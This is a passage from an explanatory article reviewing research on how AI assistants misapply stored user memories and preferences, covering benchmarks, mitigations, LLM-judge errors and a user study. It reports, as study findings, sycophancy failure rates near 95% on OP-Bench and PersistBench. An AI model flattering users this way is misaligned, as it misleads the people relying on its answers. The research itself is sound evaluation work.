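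The kind of preference may matter more. A model can leave out a joke or an emoji and keep the rest of the letter, but to set aside a preference for hand-poured coffee, it has to recommend a different drink. BenchPreS also names the recipient and the task, and there are well-known norms for writing to a court clerk, whereas in PairPref the model has to work out why hiccups or a wristband should change its answer. Yoon and colleagues also made their cases clearer by keeping only preferences on which all three annotators agreed.

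The scores also measure different things, since BenchPreS counts each preference separately while PairPref requires two good answers for one success. The models differ as well, so it is unclear how much each explanation contributes. Running both prompts on both benchmarks with the same models would help separate them.

Maya's correction "Keep it short" resembles the cases in BenchPreS because it is about style and the assistant knows who will read the email. It also resembles those in PairPref because the assistant has to infer whether the news is bad for that reader. A selective prompt is easy to try, but a developer should check whether it fixes both kinds of error or just makes the assistant ignore more corrections.

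### Other ways to misuse a memory

Over-application isn't always a matter of following a preference or ignoring it. Feng and colleagues give each preference one of three roles. The assistant should ignore it, let it support the answer alongside other considerations, or let it dominate. Confusing these roles leads to three kinds of error:

- A filter bubble occurs when the answer contains only what matches the preference, although general suggestions would also have been useful.
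- Redundant information means the answer mixes personal and general suggestions when the user wanted only one kind.
- Under-personalization is another name for under-application.

In the RPEval benchmark, people correctly ignored 86% of the preferences that should have no influence. The four models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, ignored between 6% and 38%. The models rarely personalized too little, but they often produced filter bubbles and redundant information.

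Prompting did little good here. On requests with several stored preferences, a reminder to check whether each one applied left accuracy at about 40%. On failures collected from a large commercial assistant, it lowered accuracy from 54.8% to 24.1%. Feng and colleagues did better with a method that asks how the user would have phrased the request if they had wanted the preference to apply. In symbols, for a possible intention *i*, a request *q* and a memory *m*:

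P(*i* | *q*, *m*) ∝ P(*q* | *i*, *m*) × P(*i* | *m*)

An LLM writes the request it would expect under each intention and compares it with the real one. It also ranks how plausible each intention is given the memory, and the method picks the intention with the best combined rank. Accuracy rose to 52.2% on the benchmark and 83.4% on the failures from the commercial assistant. For Maya's assistant, the method would work only if her requests contained clues to her intention. "Tell Daniel the meeting's off" might suggest a short note, but she may phrase all her requests that way.

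*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) divides misuse into irrelevance, sycophancy and repetition. An answer is irrelevant if it brings in personal details that the question doesn't call for. An assistant is repetitive if it gives similar answers to different questions because it draws on the same memories. The paper measures repetition by subtracting the average cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings from 1.

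Adding a memory system lowered OP-Bench scores by 26.2% to 61.1% compared with the same model without it, and more elaborate systems tended to do worse. With GPT-4o-mini, plain retrieval reduced the score by 32.7%, while MemU, which also organizes and summarizes memories, reduced it by 51.3%. But the comparison favours having no memory, because a model that has no information about the user can't bring up irrelevant personal details, and it scored nearly 100% on the part that tests for them. Hu and colleagues therefore also ran a test of useful memory. The remedies that improved OP-Bench scores most, by up to 20.0%, often lowered scores on this second test, by up to 8.5%.

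### Sorting memories under headings

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested a remedy that keeps every memory. An LLM sorts the memories into areas of life such as health, employment and finance, and the software puts them in the input under those headings instead of in one long list. In the best version, the LLM could add up to two headings of its own. They tested seven models on PersistBench, the benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues on which a similarity threshold had removed most of the useful memories. The table gives average failure rates.

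| Method | Leakage between areas of life | Failure to use a needed memory |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Headings, with new ones allowed | about 47% | 20.7% |
| Similarity threshold of 0.5 | 24.4% | 71.3% |
| One list, with a prompt to ignore memories unless clearly necessary | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Headings and the same prompt | 25.4% | 30.7% |

Headings reduced leakage in all seven models, by 8.8 points on average, without making useful memories harder to use. The restrictive prompt reduced leakage by more than three times as much, but it made useful memories harder to use, as Pulipaka and colleagues had also found. Combining headings with the prompt worked slightly better than the prompt alone. Sycophancy failure rates stayed around 95% with or without headings.

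The method works best when a memory clearly belongs in one area. It would keep Maya's health out of her work emails, but corrections A and B would both fall under employment. The software could use narrower headings, such as "routine updates" and "bad news", but email 3 belongs under both. The tests also averaged at most about 16 memories per request, far fewer than an assistant might collect in a year.

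### When the judge makes mistakes

Most of these tests rely on an LLM to judge the answers, and its errors affect the scores in a predictable way. Yoon and colleagues compared their judge with a human annotator on 300 messages, and the two agreed 88.67% of the time. Suppose all the disagreements were mistakes by the judge, and that it was equally likely to see a preference that wasn't there and to miss one that was. With an error rate *e* = 0.1133 and a true misapplication rate *m*, the measured rate would be:

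*m*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *m*)*e*

A true rate of 20% would then appear as 26.8%, and a model that never misapplied a preference would score 11.3%. On these assumptions, Gemini 3 Pro's 12.8% with the selective prompt would correspond to a true rate of about 2%, and its 86.5% with the default prompt to about 97%. The judge would have made the selective prompt look less effective than it was. If the judge's mistakes went mostly in one direction, these estimates would change, so a developer should measure false alarms and misses separately.

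In BenchPreS, people had already decided which preferences should apply, so the judge only had to check which ones appeared in the message. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs can do both at once. It used 403 scenarios, each with one good response and one flawed one. The judge read the user's history and said whether a response used it correctly, too little or too much.

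On a subset that people also judged, people identified 94.4% of the responses that used the history too little, while the best LLM identified 63.9%. The LLMs labelled 26.6% of these responses as having the opposite problem, using information that shouldn't apply. If Maya's assistant ignored correction A in 30 emails and never over-applied it, a judge with this error rate would report about eight over-applications. The developer might then make the assistant more cautious about applying corrections, which would make the real problem worse.

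Choosing a judge also involves a trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false alarms. Kimi K2.5 recognized 66.5% of all errors but wrongly flagged 24.6% of the good responses, while Qwen3-32B recognized only 32.0% of the errors but wrongly flagged just 2.5% of the good responses. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history helped only slightly. Developers are therefore better off having people decide in advance where a correction applies, and giving the judge a narrower question.

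### Simulated and real users

Nearly all the users in these tests are invented, which lets a researcher give them exact preferences, change one circumstance at a time and know the right answer. But they may be unrealistically consistent and well informed. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about how an assistant should interact with its user, the simulated user is instructed never to invent names, dates or file paths, and to admit when it doesn't remember a detail, whereas real users misremember things and contradict themselves. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic requests may not capture how varied and unpredictable people are, and that they tested only single questions in English.

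*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead asked 87 people to judge answers to their own past ChatGPT requests. For each request, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with memories about that person and one without. The participants said which answer they would rather receive, and the researchers kept 821 judgments.

| Instruction about memories | Preferred answer with memory | Preferred answer without | About the same |
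|---|---|---|---|
| Use only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

On average, memory gave these users no clear benefit, and they liked it less when the model used it more aggressively. Results varied by model: with the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory (48.1% to 36.5%) but Gemini 3.1 Pro's without it (59.5% to 30.7%). An LLM judge that saw the same memories predicted people's clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. The automatic judges also chose the answers with memory much more often than people did, so a developer who relied on one would tend to build an assistant that uses memories too much. Training a judge on the participants' judgments raised accuracy to 72.8%.

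These figures don't show how often memory helps in everyday use, because the researchers picked requests where it had substantially changed the answer. The memories were also mostly facts and general preferences, and people may care more about an assistant following a correction they took the trouble to make.

Ten participants repeated some of their judgments three days later and preferred the same answer only 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first found one answer much better and 58.6% where they had found it slightly better. If each judgment had an 80% chance of matching a person's stable preference, two judgments would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. An assistant that always predicted the stable preference would match only 80% of a single set of judgments. Maya may be more consistent about the length of her emails, but a developer should have her judge some pairs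 twice before counting every disagreement as the assistant's error.

Three days is also too short to show whether an assistant gets better as corrections accumulate. Zhou and colleagues drew on two months of one person's sessions but didn't watch that person work with the improved agent. A study that followed many people for months as they corrected their own assistants would be much better evidence, but there doesn't seem to be one yet. It could measure under-application by how often users repeat an old correction, and over-application by how often they undo something the assistant did because of one. These counts wouldn't be enough on their own, because people may also stop correcting an assistant they have given up on. To check for this, the researchers could, with the user's consent, leave a stored correction out of a few randomly chosen tasks and see whether the user changes those results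 more often.
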